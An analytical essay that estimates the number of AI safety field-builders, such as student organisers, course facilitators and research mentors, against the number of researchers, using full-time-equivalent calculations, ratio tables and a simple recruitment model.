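In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. It also claimed on its website to have supported more than 120 organisers and helped start more than 40 groups, but those are running totals. By September 2026, it was supporting over 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 when it began (Kairos, 2026). Some of that growth probably just reflects the change of funder, because groups that Open Philanthropy already funded would have moved to Kairos.

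The 2025 figures give about 1.3 organisers per university. If that ratio still held in 2026, 100 organisers would mean nearly 80 universities. But the ratio understates how many people run a typical group, because each organiser has to apply to Pathfinder separately. Kairos recommended in 2026 that all of a group's main organisers apply, but some won't, and others won't be accepted. There seems to be no figure for average committee size.

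The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that looks for students willing to start groups, found in mid-2026 that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had one. This share can't be extrapolated to the rest of the world, because the initiative concentrated on the United States and highly ranked universities are probably more likely to have a group. *AI Safety University Organizing*, an October 2024 guide based on the views of organisers at 13 groups, describes rapid growth in the number of groups worldwide.

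There is even less information on city and national groups. AISafety.com has a directory of local communities, which would help in building a list, but it doesn't give the number of people who run them. Some national groups also have paid staff. In 2026, Safe AI Netherlands advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for a part-time course facilitator in Utrecht, at a salary of €50,000 to €60,000. Kairos plans to fund regional organisers who each serve several groups, which will make "organisers per group" a less useful number.

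A rough working figure for universities is 300 organisers, based on 100 groups with three each. Published data support only about 100 of these organisers, and the rest are assumed.

### Course facilitators

The figure of more than 40 facilitators comes from Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a job advertisement from May 2026. The figure is for "active technical facilitators", so it may leave out people who lead groups on governance or general strategy. It's also second-hand, since Jack & Jill is a recruitment service. No other recent headcount seems to be public.

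BlueDot Impact's 2026 *Facilitator* job description lists groups of 6 to 10 participants and about five hours of work per session, three to prepare and two to lead the discussion. The AGI strategy course has five sessions and the technical course has six. BlueDot pays $250 a session for a facilitator's first group, or about $50 an hour, and $150 for each additional group, because the preparation carries over. At the same hourly rate, an additional group would take about three hours a session.

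The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of facilitators, because one person can lead many groups. *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, an advertisement for BlueDot posts starting in January 2025, offered each fellow 5 to 10 groups, at 12 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks. The number of groups also changes during a course. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) describes how BlueDot kept most groups to eight or nine people, broke up those that became too small and moved their members elsewhere. Some facilitators may therefore have lost their group before that course ended.

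The courses have also become shorter. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, an undated page for an earlier version of BlueDot's programme, lists a commitment of five hours a week during the taught part and two to three during a project phase in weeks 8 to 12. That comes to roughly 45 to 50 hours per group, compared with 25 to 30 now. Forty facilitators with one group each would have done much more work then than now.

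Other courses add facilitators that nobody has counted:

- AI Safety Collab invited local groups to run an eight-week course between August and October 2025, with an optional four-week project. It supplied the curriculum and trained facilitators, but the groups ran the course themselves.
- AI Safety Global Society's *Expression of interest* sought facilitators and teaching assistants for about ten hours a week over eight weeks. The programme was still applying for funding, so these were planned roles.
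- Anyone can run a version of BlueDot's courses largely without permission, as Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, explained. BlueDot need not know who leads those groups.

### From hours to full-time equivalents

For part-time roles described in hours per week, the FTE formula becomes

FTE = people × hours per week × weeks per year ÷ hours in a full-time year

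In the examples below, a full-time year is 40 hours a week for 46 weeks, or 1,840 hours, which leaves six weeks for holidays.

For BlueDot's facilitators, it's easier to start with the participants. The May 2026 advertisement gave about 3,000 participants a year. In groups of eight, they need 375 groups. If each group takes five hours a week for five weeks, the total is

375 × 5 × 5 ÷ 1,840 ≈ 5.1 FTE

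Six sessions instead of five would raise the estimate to 6.1 FTE. If nearly all the groups were additional ones for experienced facilitators, at three hours a session, it would be closer to 3. So leading every BlueDot group for a year takes the equivalent of between three and six full-time jobs, whether 375 people lead one group each or 40 people lead about nine each. BlueDot hopes to reach 10,000 participants a year, which would take about 17 FTE on the first calculation's assumptions.

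This estimate is probably too high for AI safety, because the 3,000 may include people on BlueDot's biosecurity course. But it doesn't depend on the uncertain figure of 40 facilitators. For this kind of work, the FTE total is easier to estimate than the headcount.

For organisers it's the other way round. Kairos gives a headcount of 100, but there seems to be no published figure for their hours. The Seeding Initiative calls organising a huge time commitment, especially in a new group, where the founder often works alone. Suppose they average eight hours a week over two 14-week semesters. Then the total is

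100 × 8 × 28 ÷ 1,840 ≈ 12 FTE

The 100 organisers who apply for a fellowship would amount to 6 FTE if they worked four hours a week, and 23 if they worked fifteen. The other 200 organisers in the working figure are probably less involved. At three hours a week they would add 9 FTE to the 12 estimated for the first 100, so all 300 would do the work of about 21 full-time staff.

The number of people in this formula has to be the average number active at one time. If half of Kairos's 100 organisers handed over to someone new in January, 150 people would have held the role during the year, but they would still have done 12 FTE of work.

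The OECD's cutoff of 0.1 FTE would be 184 hours a year here, which excludes anyone who leads only a single short course. An organiser who works eight hours a week does 224 hours in a year and would be counted, while one who works six hours a week does 168 and would not. BlueDot's teaching fellows, who worked 192 to 480 hours, would all have been counted. The cutoff would remove most of the people but a smaller part of the work, so it's better not to apply it when counting field-building in FTEs.

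### One person in several roles

BlueDot presents facilitating partly as something researchers can do alongside their research. A researcher who facilitates for two hours a week throughout the year adds one to a headcount of researchers and one to a headcount of facilitators. In a 40-hour week, those two hours are only 0.05 FTE of field-building, which leaves 0.95 FTE of research. If the two hours are on top of a 40-hour research week, the shares are 2/42 and 40/42, which round to the same numbers.

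For a headcount, it is sensible to list each person under the role that took most of their AI safety hours over the year and to record any other roles separately. For FTEs, each person's hours can be split by role, with their total capped at 1 FTE. An hour that could belong to two roles should be counted only once.

Double-counting hours matters most in student groups. An organiser who leads the group's reading course may report eight hours a week of organising that already include the discussion. Adding five hours for facilitating would then count the same hours twice, and removing duplicate names wouldn't fix this.

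A student might organise for eight hours a week over 28 weeks, lead one five-week BlueDot group, and join a SPAR project. In October 2024 Kairos said SPAR trainees usually commit 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. At ten hours a week for 13 weeks, the student would do 130 hours of research on the SPAR project, in addition to 224 hours of organising and 25 of facilitating. The student would appear once on each of three lists. Under the rule above, the student counts as one organiser and contributes about 0.14 FTE of field-building and 0.07 FTE of research as a trainee.

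Kairos also pays current and former organisers to mentor newer ones. In 2025, its *Pathfinder Fellowship* page for mentors listed a weekly one-hour call for three weeks, then roughly monthly calls and short check-ins with staff, which comes to perhaps eight hours a semester. Listing these mentors separately would count many organisers twice and add very little working time to the total.

Such overlaps hardly affect the number of researchers. Even if researchers led every BlueDot group, counting that work as field-building would remove only about 5 of the 904 FTE in the adjusted 2025 count. But adding 40 facilitators to a list of around 200 paid field-builders would make it 20% longer.

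### Mentors in research programmes

Research mentors are harder to classify because, as with professors, an hour of supervision can be both research and training. SPAR's mentors propose projects and supervise the trainees who join them. For the spring 2026 round, SPAR let mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week for three months and offered them help with their own research in return. In its December 2025 announcement of the round, SPAR listed more than 130 projects and said that mentors gain experience managing research.

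SPAR doesn't seem to publish its number of mentors, but the number of projects is a reasonable stand-in, although some mentors may share a project or run two. The autumn 2025 round had 80 projects and 309 trainees, or nearly four trainees per project. At that ratio, the 500 or more trainees expected in autumn 2026 would mean about 130 projects again. Two rounds of 130 make 260 mentoring places in 2026. At 2 to 10 hours a week for 13 weeks, that is 4 to 18 FTE.

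Most SPAR mentoring counts as research under the OECD's test for supervision, because the project belongs to the mentor and would exist in some form without the trainee. Mentoring on BlueDot's project courses counts as training, because the mentor helps participants finish their own projects. BlueDot Impact's *Mentor* job description asks for about 20 hours over four sessions, with about four hours of individual support and a one-hour group check-in per session.

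A good default is therefore to classify mentors' time by whose project it is. This is imperfect because SPAR mentors also read applications, explain basic methods and give career advice, all of which count as field-building. Mentors who keep no record of this time could report a rough split between research and field-building. Some of this work may soon move to paid staff, because Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support less experienced mentors.

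MATS publishes less information that would help with this count. According to the notes for a January 2026 episode of BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* podcast, MATS grew from 15 to 175 fellows, but there seems to be no matching figure for mentors or their hours. If each mentor took two or three fellows, 175 fellows would need about 60 to 90 mentors. Most of them probably have research jobs and are already in the researcher count.

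The table brings together the groups for which there is enough information to make an estimate.

| Role, in 2026 | Places in a year | Hours per place | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder organisers | 100 | 224 (assumed) | 12 |
| Leaders of BlueDot groups | 375 | 25 | 5 |
| SPAR mentors | 260 | 26–130 | 4–18 |
| Total | 735 | | 21–36 |

The 735 places might represent only 270 people, if 40 facilitators lead all the BlueDot groups and the same 130 mentors take part in both SPAR rounds. If SPAR mentoring counts as research, 475 places and about 17 FTE of field-building remain. City groups, the other 200 university organisers and courses outside BlueDot would add to these totals.

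### What a survey would have to ask

Existing records could settle part of the count without a survey. BlueDot pays its facilitators by the session at a rate based on $50 an hour, so dividing a year's payments by 50 would give the hours worked, and every $92,000 would equal one FTE (1,840 hours). The total should include payments for individual mentoring, which BlueDot pays at the same rate. Kairos could report how many different people held a Pathfinder place over a year, instead of only the number per semester.

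For everyone else, a single questionnaire would be enough if it asked for:

- a name or email address, so that the survey team could match people across lists
- every AI safety role held in the past 12 months, with the organisation and the start and end dates
- hours per week in each role, including preparation, with no hour entered twice
- the person's main occupation, and whether each role was paid
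- for facilitators, the number of groups led, and for organisers, the number of other people who run the group
- for mentors, whose project it was and roughly how much time went on training rather than research

Asking organisers how many organisers their group has would show how many people had not replied. If 60 groups reported 180 organisers in total and only 90 answered, the survey team would know that it had reached half. It could then ask a few of the others about their hours before assuming that they resembled the first 90, since the busiest organisers may be the most or the least likely to reply.

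Kairos, BlueDot and SPAR could send the questionnaire to the people they already support or pay, and local groups could pass it on to those who run courses on their own. Kairos is also piloting Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their details, which might help match names. October or March would be a good time to send the questionnaire, because in July many student organisers have handed over their roles and their successors haven't started.

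## The ratio of researchers to field-builders under different definitions

The tables in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* have no category for field-building. They list 1,093 researchers (604 technical and 489 non-technical FTE), so a ratio can't be calculated from them directly. But several rows are for organisations that mainly train, house or fund researchers. Reclassifying those rows as field-builders gives a ratio between two groups that the same person counted at the same time and in the same way.

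### Field-builders in the researcher tables

The technical table has five such rows, totalling 58 FTE: MATS (20), Constellation (18), LISA (10), Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, or AISST (5), and PIBBSS (5). McAleese didn't say whether these are the organisations' own staff or researchers who were training or working there, and this probably varies by row.

MATS says its main goal is to grow the research fields of AI safety and security. Its research managers describe their job as creating good conditions for the people who do the research. The 20 FTE are probably staff, because MATS cohorts have around 100 fellows. MATS had about 45 employees by May 2026, according to its job advertisement *Head of People* (2026).

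The 18 at Constellation are harder to classify. Constellation finds people for important jobs in the field, helps founders and existing organisations, and runs events and a research centre in Berkeley. Nobody on its staff page works there as a researcher, so its employees all count as field-builders. But before McAleese's count, it had advertised a full-time staff of 11. The other seven may be later hires, or researchers with desks at the centre.

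The LISA row has 10 FTE, although LISA itself had five full-time staff in early 2025. This may be because the row also covers "related programs". The 10 FTE can't include everyone in LISA's London office, which houses several training programmes and Apollo Research, because Apollo alone has 19 FTE in its own row. LISA's main funder at the time, Open Philanthropy, seems to have seen it as field-building too. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a grant of about $1.6 million under "capacity building".

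The two smallest rows are mixed cases. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* described a research-focused student group that aimed to get undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. The group, now called AISST, runs introductory reading groups on technical safety and on policy. Its members also produced more than 24 papers and governance works in a single summer, according to AISST (2024). Many of them spent that summer in other cities, so some of the work may belong to organisations that have their own rows.

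Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, runs a three-month fellowship that pairs specialists in subjects such as neuroscience and economics with AI safety mentors. It also has an in-house research division. In early 2026 it was advertising for both a fellowship director and research scientists.

Moving all 58 FTE, along with the 15 at the funder Open Philanthropy, leaves 1,020 researchers and 73 field-builders, or about 14 to 1.

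Apart Research, which describes itself as both a field-building and a research organisation, has 30 FTE in the technical table, more than any of these. It runs weekend hackathons, and the most promising teams can go on to a programme of a few weeks and then a fellowship of several months. Moving its 30 FTE to the field-builder count as well gives 990 researchers and 103 field-builders, or 9.6 to 1.

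However, most of those 30 are probably not staff. In the first half of 2025, Apart Research asked donors to fund eight full-time staff and aimed to support more than 30 fellows at a time. By November it had about four full-time staff. If four of the 30 were staff and the other 26 were fellows, who are trainees rather than field-builders, correcting this one row raises the ratio by a third, to 990 to 77, or 12.9 to 1.

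The comparisons below start from a ratio of 9.6 researchers to 1 field-builder, which comes from classifying everyone at an organisation by its main purpose. That rule isn't obviously right for Apart Research or the two mixed cases. Leaving AISST and PIBBSS with the researchers would raise the ratio to 10.8.

### Small changes to the smaller group

If there are R researchers and F field-builders, moving x people from the first group to the second changes the ratio from R/F to

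(R − x) ÷ (F + x)

Because F is so much smaller than R, adding a field-builder changes the ratio far more than adding a researcher. Ten more field-builders would lower the ratio from 9.6 to 8.8, while ten more researchers would raise it only to 9.7. It would take about 96 extra researchers to offset ten extra field-builders. Unfortunately, the data on field-builders are also worse than the data on researchers.

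Ratios are better compared by division than by subtraction. Tripling the number of researchers raises the ratio by 19, and tripling the number of field-builders lowers it by 6.4, but both change it by a factor of three.

### Changing one choice at a time

The 990 FTE still include 79 at advocacy groups. Counting those 79 in neither group gives a ratio of 911 to 103, or 8.8 to 1. Also excluding the 91 FTE at government bodies and the two organisations for whistleblowers and monitoring lowers the ratio to 8.0 to 1.

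Counting the 79 advocates as field-builders instead of researchers has a much larger effect. Some people would count them this way, since 80,000 Hours includes explaining the risks to the public in its definition of field-building. The ratio then falls to 911 to 182, or 5.0 to 1, because the advocates were only 8% of the researchers but are 43% of the enlarged group of field-builders.

The technical table has 516 FTE researchers left after the moves. Comparing them with all 103 field-builders also gives 5.0 to 1, but that total includes field-builders who support governance work. Open Philanthropy funds governance as well as technical work, and several of the research managers at MATS specialise in governance. A fair technical ratio would include only the field-building that serves technical researchers. If field-builders divide their time between technical and non-technical people in proportion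 to the size of each group, the ratio returns to 9.6 to 1.

Counting research managers as researchers raises the ratio to 11.1. On their latest staff pages, about 31 of 71 people at MATS and 7 of 33 at Constellation manage research. Applying those shares to the 2025 rows gives about 13 FTE research managers.

McAleese's tables omit organisations such as 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and Kairos because he wasn't looking for field-builders. The figures closest in time to his count are about 33 field-builders at 80,000 Hours in early 2026, three at Kairos in January 2026, and seven at BlueDot Impact before it expanded. Including these organisations would add about 43 field-builders.

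The tables also undercount grantmakers, since they include only the 15 FTE at Open Philanthropy. Using the midpoint of Hazell's worldwide range, 45, adds 30 more. With both additions there are 176 field-builders and the ratio is 5.6 to 1. Including Horizon, Tarbell and the other programmes for which no staff numbers were available would lower the ratio further.

The ratio depends on whether part-timers are counted by hours or by head. The 100 student organisers supported by Kairos and the 40 or so facilitators at BlueDot do the work of about 17 full-time staff. Counting them as 17 full-time equivalents lowers the ratio only to 8.3 to 1, while counting them as 140 people lowers it to 4.1 to 1. Using the rougher figure of 300 organisers instead of 100 gives 443 field-builders and a ratio of 2.2 to 1.

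Even a headcount of 300 may be too low, because it assumes three organisers per group. The AI safety student group at Georgia Tech has a ten-member executive board, and more than 70 students take part in its six-week fellowship each semester. This group is probably one of the larger ones, but if 100 universities had boards of that size, there would be 1,000 organisers, and field-builders would outnumber researchers.

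That result would mean little, because it compares a headcount with a count of FTEs. A student who helps run a group for three hours a week would count as much as a full-time scientist. If the count includes part-time students as field-builders, it should also include students who do research part-time as researchers. SPAR alone expected more than 500 trainees in one round in 2026. Adding 500 of them to the researchers raises the ratio that includes 140 part-time field-builders from 4.1 to 6.1.

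If the 80,000 Hours estimate of "a few thousand" means 3,000 researchers, the ratio is 29 to 1. Anything from 2,000 to 4,000 gives a ratio between 19 and 39 to 1. But the estimate covers everyone who works on the risks, so some of those people must be field-builders. A search wide enough to find 2,000 more researchers would also find more people who train or fund them. About 310 field-builders would bring the ratio back to 9.6 to 1.

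The table ranks these choices by how much each one changes the ratio when everything else stays as it was.

| Choice | Researchers | Field-builders | Ratio | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 990 | 103 | 9.6 | |
| Add 340 part-timers as heads | 990 | 443 | 2.2 | ÷ 4.3 |
| Use 3,000 for researchers | 3,000 | 103 | 29 | × 3.0 |
| Add 140 part-timers as heads | 990 | 243 | 4.1 | ÷ 2.4 |
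| Count technical researchers only | 516 | 103 | 5.0 | ÷ 1.9 |
| Count advocates as field-builders | 911 | 182 | 5.0 | ÷ 1.9 |
| Add missing organisations and grantmakers | 990 | 176 | 5.6 | ÷ 1.7 |
| Leave Apart Research with the researchers | 1,020 | 73 | 14.0 | × 1.5 |
| Leave out advocates, watchdogs and officials | 820 | 103 | 8.0 | ÷ 1.2 |
| Add the same 140 part-timers as 17 FTE | 990 | 120 | 8.3 | ÷ 1.2 |
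| Count research managers as researchers | 1,003 | 90 | 11.1 | × 1.2 |
| Leave out advocates only | 911 | 103 | 8.8 | ÷ 1.1 |

Counting each part-timer as one person changes the ratio most, though this is a choice of unit rather than a disagreement about what field-building is. Leaving out advocates barely changes it, although advocates and officials make a big difference to the number of governance researchers. The effect of the missing organisations ranks in the middle, but it is the most likely to grow, since nobody has a complete list of them.

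### Counts from different dates

All these ratios use researcher numbers from September 2025, and most of the field-builder numbers are from within about six months of that. The part-time figures are later, but they amount to too few FTEs to change the ratios much.

Mixing dates for the paid staff would change the ratio a lot. MATS went from 20 FTE in McAleese's table to about 45 employees in May 2026 and 71 in November. BlueDot Impact nearly tripled its staff in 2026 and planned to reach 50 people within another year. Replacing the 2025 figures for just MATS and Constellation with those from their latest staff pages would bring the number of field-builders to 169 and the ratio to 5.9.

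That fall is overstated, because the number of researchers also grew in the meantime. If it grew by 30% a year, a little below the estimates for the early 2020s, there would have been about 1,340 researchers by November 2026, and the ratio would be 8.0. Nobody has published a new count of researchers, so it isn't clear whether field-building grew faster than research. The growth of these two organisations is only weak evidence that it did, since others may have grown more slowly, and Apart Research shrank in 2025.

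### Combining the choices

The best available ratio would combine several of these choices. If one choice changes the number of researchers and another changes the number of field-builders, their effects on the ratio multiply. If both change the same group, the people have to be added up before calculating the ratio. For example, the missing organisations and the 140 part-timers together lower the ratio to 3.1, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 2.4.

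A reasonable combination is to count people who mainly do research on one side and all field-building work, in FTEs, on the other:

- There are 820 researchers after leaving out advocates, watchdogs and officials.
- The 176 paid field-builders fall to 150 if 26 of the people at Apart Research were fellows.
- Part-time organisers and facilitators add 17 FTE, for a total of 167.

This gives 4.9 researchers per field-builder. The figure is about half the starting ratio, mainly because the tables left out so many field-builders.

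The counts of researchers and field-builders are both probably too low. Ten more field-building organisations with five staff each would bring the number of field-builders to 217 and lower the ratio to 3.8 researchers per field-builder. The generous corrections for university groups, independent researchers and AI companies would add about 630 technical researchers, which would raise the ratio to 8.7 if the number of field-builders stayed at 167. A range of about 4 to 9 researchers per field-builder in late 2025 therefore seems reasonable when both groups are measured in FTEs. Ratios well outside this range usually result from treating the two groups differently, such as by counting heads for one and FTEs for the other, or by defining one broadly and the other narrowly.

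The range shows the ratio under particular corrections and has no formal confidence level. A complete list of field-building organisations could still bring the ratio below 4.

### Researchers and advocates

Another ratio compares researchers with advocates. In 2025 an American advocate published a count of 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 to 1. He argued that the field produced more policy ideas than its people could present to politicians.

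He classified people mostly by job title, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and people in government relations, communications or public engagement in the other. He divided managers according to what their staff did, or half and half if he couldn't tell, and split operations and fundraising staff in the same proportions as the rest of their organisation. This is more precise than giving everyone at an organisation the same label, as in the 2025 tables. But he didn't publish the list of names, so readers can't check individual decisions.

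The count of 55.75 covers people who try to change policy, few of whom train or fund anyone. It leaves out technical researchers, government employees, and organisations that focus on field-building, recruiting, fundraising or conferences, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio of researchers to field-builders.

The ratio of researchers to advocates is fairly stable under different assumptions. The advocate left out the ten people at his own organisation, which was running out of money. Adding all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1 to 1. He also left out 22 people at the forecasting group Epoch AI. Adding them as researchers, instead of adding those ten advocates, would raise the ratio to 4.0 to 1. He estimated that the ratio would still be almost 3 to 1 if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as effectively as a professional.

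The 2025 tables give a similar ratio for the whole world, with about 304 governance researchers and 79 FTE at advocacy groups, or 3.8 to 1. The two ratios are close partly by luck, since one count covers a single country and goes by job title, while the other goes by organisation. But ratios are easier to reproduce when both groups are of roughly similar size and work at organisations with public staff pages. Ratios involving field-builders are harder to reproduce because there are fewer field-builders, and many are students who aren't on any payroll.

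### How to check a ratio

Anyone who comes across a ratio of researchers to field-builders should check a few things before using it:

- **The number of field-builders.** The ratio alone can hide how small this number is. If it is around 100, missing one organisation the size of MATS could change the result by a third or more.
- **The unit on each side.** Both should be FTEs or both should be heads, and a headcount should include part-time researchers as well as part-time organisers.
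- **People in both groups.** Adding the 103 field-builders without removing them from the researchers gives 10.6 to 1 instead of 9.6.
- **People in neither group.** Fellows, advocates, officials and support staff can go on either side or be left out, and the person quoting the ratio should say which.
- **Stocks and flows.** Adding the 2,000 research fellows expected to train during 2026 to the 990 researchers would triple the ratio, although most of them train for only a few months.
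- **The dates.** When teams double in a year, a gap of even six months between the two counts matters.
- **The scope.** A ratio for technical research should leave out field-builders who serve governance, and a ratio for one country should leave out those who mainly serve another.

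## What the ratio shows about recruiters who produce recruiters

Some people worry that field-builders mainly recruit more field-builders, so the field grows without doing more research. Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) made this argument about effective altruism in *EA risks falling into a meta trap* (2015), before most AI safety programmes existed. He accepted that someone who recruits two people to a cause may do more good than someone who works on it alone. But he argued that each step between the recruiter and the work is another way for the plan to fail. In his example, a donor pays an employee to find mentors for student groups, whose members will later give to charity. If the groups teach their members that starting more groups is the best thing to do, the charities get nothing.

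Hurford didn't think effective altruism had reached that point. He gave to recruitment projects and aimed to split his donations evenly between them and charities that help people directly. One reader replied that most people today have jobs that make other people's work more productive, and that the growth of such jobs has accompanied progress. The essay *Now what?* raises the same worry about AI safety, arguing that recruiting others makes sense for one person, but that if everyone did it, nobody would do the research.

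The ratio of researchers to field-builders only indirectly tests the worry that recruiters produce more recruiters. That worry is about who recruits whom and what the recruits go on to do, while the ratio compares the number of people in each group at one time. Many field-builders also recruit nobody. For example, a grantmaker may fund established scientists, and nearly half the staff at MATS manage research projects.

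### A two-group model

A simple model connects the flows to the ratio. Suppose there are R researchers and F field-builders, and field-builders bring in everyone who joins. Each one recruits b people a year. A share p of the recruits become field-builders and the rest become researchers. A fraction d of each group leaves every year. The yearly changes are

change in F = pbF − dF

change in R = (1 − p)bF − dR

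The number of field-builders therefore grows at the rate g = pb − d. In steady growth the number of researchers grows at the same rate, so the change in R is gR. Putting this into the second equation gives

(g + d)R = (1 − p)bF

Since g + d = pb, we can replace the left side with pbR and cancel b:

F ÷ R = p ÷ (1 − p)

If one recruit in ten becomes a field-builder (p = 0.1), the field tends towards nine researchers per field-builder, and if half do (p = 0.5), it tends towards one.

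Two of the assumptions are clearly wrong for AI safety. Some researchers arrive without any help from field-builders, for example through an ordinary doctorate. If field-builders bring in only a share c of new researchers, but still all the new field-builders, the result becomes c × p ÷ (1 − p). The two groups probably also leave at different rates. In that case p ÷ (1 − p) has to be multiplied by

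(g + researchers' leaving rate) ÷ (g + field-builders' leaving rate)

| Assumption | Researchers per field-builder, p = 0.1 | Researchers per field-builder, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Field-builders recruit everyone, and both groups leave at the same rate | 9 | 1 |
| Half of new researchers arrive by other routes | 18 | 2 |
| 30% of field-builders and 10% of researchers leave each year, and the field grows by 30% | 13.5 | 1.5 |

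Student organisers who later become researchers push the ratio up further, because each one leaves one group and joins the other.

The simple version can also be used to estimate p from the ratio, since p = F ÷ (F + R). The range of about 4 to 9 researchers per field-builder in late 2025 would mean that between 10% and 20% of recruits become field-builders, which is far from a Club Club. But the ratio responds slowly to changes in recruitment. If each field-builder recruits four people a year, p is 0.1, and a tenth of each group leaves annually, the ratio takes about two years to move halfway to its long-run value.

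A high p isn't necessarily bad for research either. Suppose a field starts with 90 researchers and 10 field-builders. Each year, every field-builder recruits two people and a tenth of each group leaves. With p = 0.1, there are 109 researchers after two years and 120 after three. With p = 0.5, there are 101 after two years but 127 after three, because the extra field-builders have started recruiting too.

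This depends on there being enough suitable people to recruit. If only 20 people a year will join however many recruiters there are, p = 0.1 gives 18 new researchers a year and p = 0.5 gives 10. Extra field-builders then take people away from research. The long-run ratio is still p ÷ (1 − p), so we can't tell from it whether field-builders are increasing or reducing the number of researchers.

### Where trainees go

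Kairos and Constellation's forecast for 2026 is the closest thing to a direct measurement of p. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), they expected about 300 trainees at seven non-research programmes and 2,000 to 2,500 at about 20 research fellowships. If all 300 became field-builders, p would be between 11% and 13%, within the range the ratio implies.

Most participants in the seven programmes won't become field-builders, however. Six of the programmes train journalists, founders, communicators or people who want to work in policy. The seventh, Pathfinder, is for organisers of university groups, but Kairos and Constellation found that the vast majority of its fellows still intended to go into research. They estimated that Pathfinder and a few places on the Astra Fellowship led to only 5 to 10 field-building hires a year.

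Those can't be the only new field-builders, because MATS, BlueDot Impact and Kairos together added nearly 50 staff in 2026. Most must come from elsewhere, including research programmes. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, took part in its pilot before he joined the organising team. Counting trainees by the type of programme they attended therefore probably underestimates p.

The figure for research fellows is also a poor guide to how many researchers join the field. It is partly extrapolated from data that ended in late 2024, and it includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, whose two rounds in 2026 may have had about 1,000 trainees in total. Some people also appear more than once. Chris Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

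Clay roughly estimated that 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety. He had no formal definition of AI safety work, and he found people through LinkedIn, where he thought a third to a half of all alumni listed their fellowship. Those who left the field have less reason to list the fellowship.

MATS also gives a figure of about 80% for its alumni, which seems to refer to people who took part before 2025. Earlier results show how much this figure depends on what counts as work. In a 2024 MATS survey, which fewer than half of the alumni answered, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing independent research. MATS also followed up 36 people who had stayed on for extra months of research in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found a job.

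None of these figures shows how many alumni became field-builders. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a start-up, but several of those start-ups, such as Apollo Research, do research.

#### BlueDot's thousand alumni

Many of the nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students with full-time AI safety jobs may work outside McAleese's lists, for example on AI policy in a ministry or on security at a technology company, so they don't necessarily make up almost all of the field of 1,100. If the field had closer to 2,000 people, and some of the former students had jobs that even a broad count would leave out, BlueDot's alumni would make up less than half of it.

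That would still be a large share, but some of those people might have joined the field without taking the course. BlueDot followed up 342 people who had taken its course in 2022. It found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, of whom 18 had been doing so before the course. Another 85 had already wanted to work in the field. BlueDot thought that most of the other 20 wouldn't have entered it otherwise. So the course may have changed the careers of about a fifth of the 105 who moved into the field after taking it, and perhaps helped the rest to get there sooner. 80,000 Hours more cautiously supposes that BlueDot made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join, which would be equivalent to about 100 careers.

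BlueDot's newer claims are harder to believe. On its website, BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, and that it has more than 10,000 alumni. If that rate applied to all of them, 2,500 people would have gotten such roles, more than twice McAleese's total for the field. Many of the alumni finished recently, and some studied biosecurity, but the main problem is that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role.

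#### What would have happened anyway

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, checked the published results of 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. She argued that a placement grows the field only if the person wouldn't have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job.

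She suggested comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed. Programmes already have the scores, and LinkedIn would often show where people work now. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to combine their data. If they also recorded which alumni went into research and which into field-building, the same study would estimate p directly.

Kidd replied that MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, even if they would have arrived eventually. Another commenter, who had worked on the ML4Good training camps, pointed out that the best few participants may matter more than all the others, and that comparing borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme.

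Even less is known about how many people leave. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?* cites a survey of about 80 people in AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, in which 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who consider leaving may stay, so the survey can't be used to set the model's leaving rates.

### Does the field need more field-builders?

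In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues that many people now joining large research and policy organisations could found a field-building organisation or be among its first employees, and would do more good that way. She reasons that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles what you would have achieved alone. This works only if such people are reasonably easy to persuade and recruiting them doesn't take too much time from your own valuable work.

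Her main evidence that people can be persuaded is her team's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without a list to choose from, respondents named the four things that had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the career advisers at 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, got 11%. Only 2% named the online version of the course that BlueDot now runs, though BlueDot had trained far fewer people by then.

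This is good evidence that field-building has reached many of the people now in the field. It is weaker evidence that field-building caused them to join, because someone already looking for a way in could still name the university group that welcomed them. The team also didn't survey people who went through the programmes and then chose other careers. And the respondents included staff of field-building organisations, so the result could be the same even if field-builders mainly recruited other field-builders.

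The survey gives a rough value for c, the share of new researchers whom field-builders recruit. If c is 0.6, a ratio of 4 to 9 researchers per field-builder implies that between 16% and 29% of the people field-builders recruit become field-builders themselves, rather than 10% to 20%. Even at 29%, most recruits become researchers.

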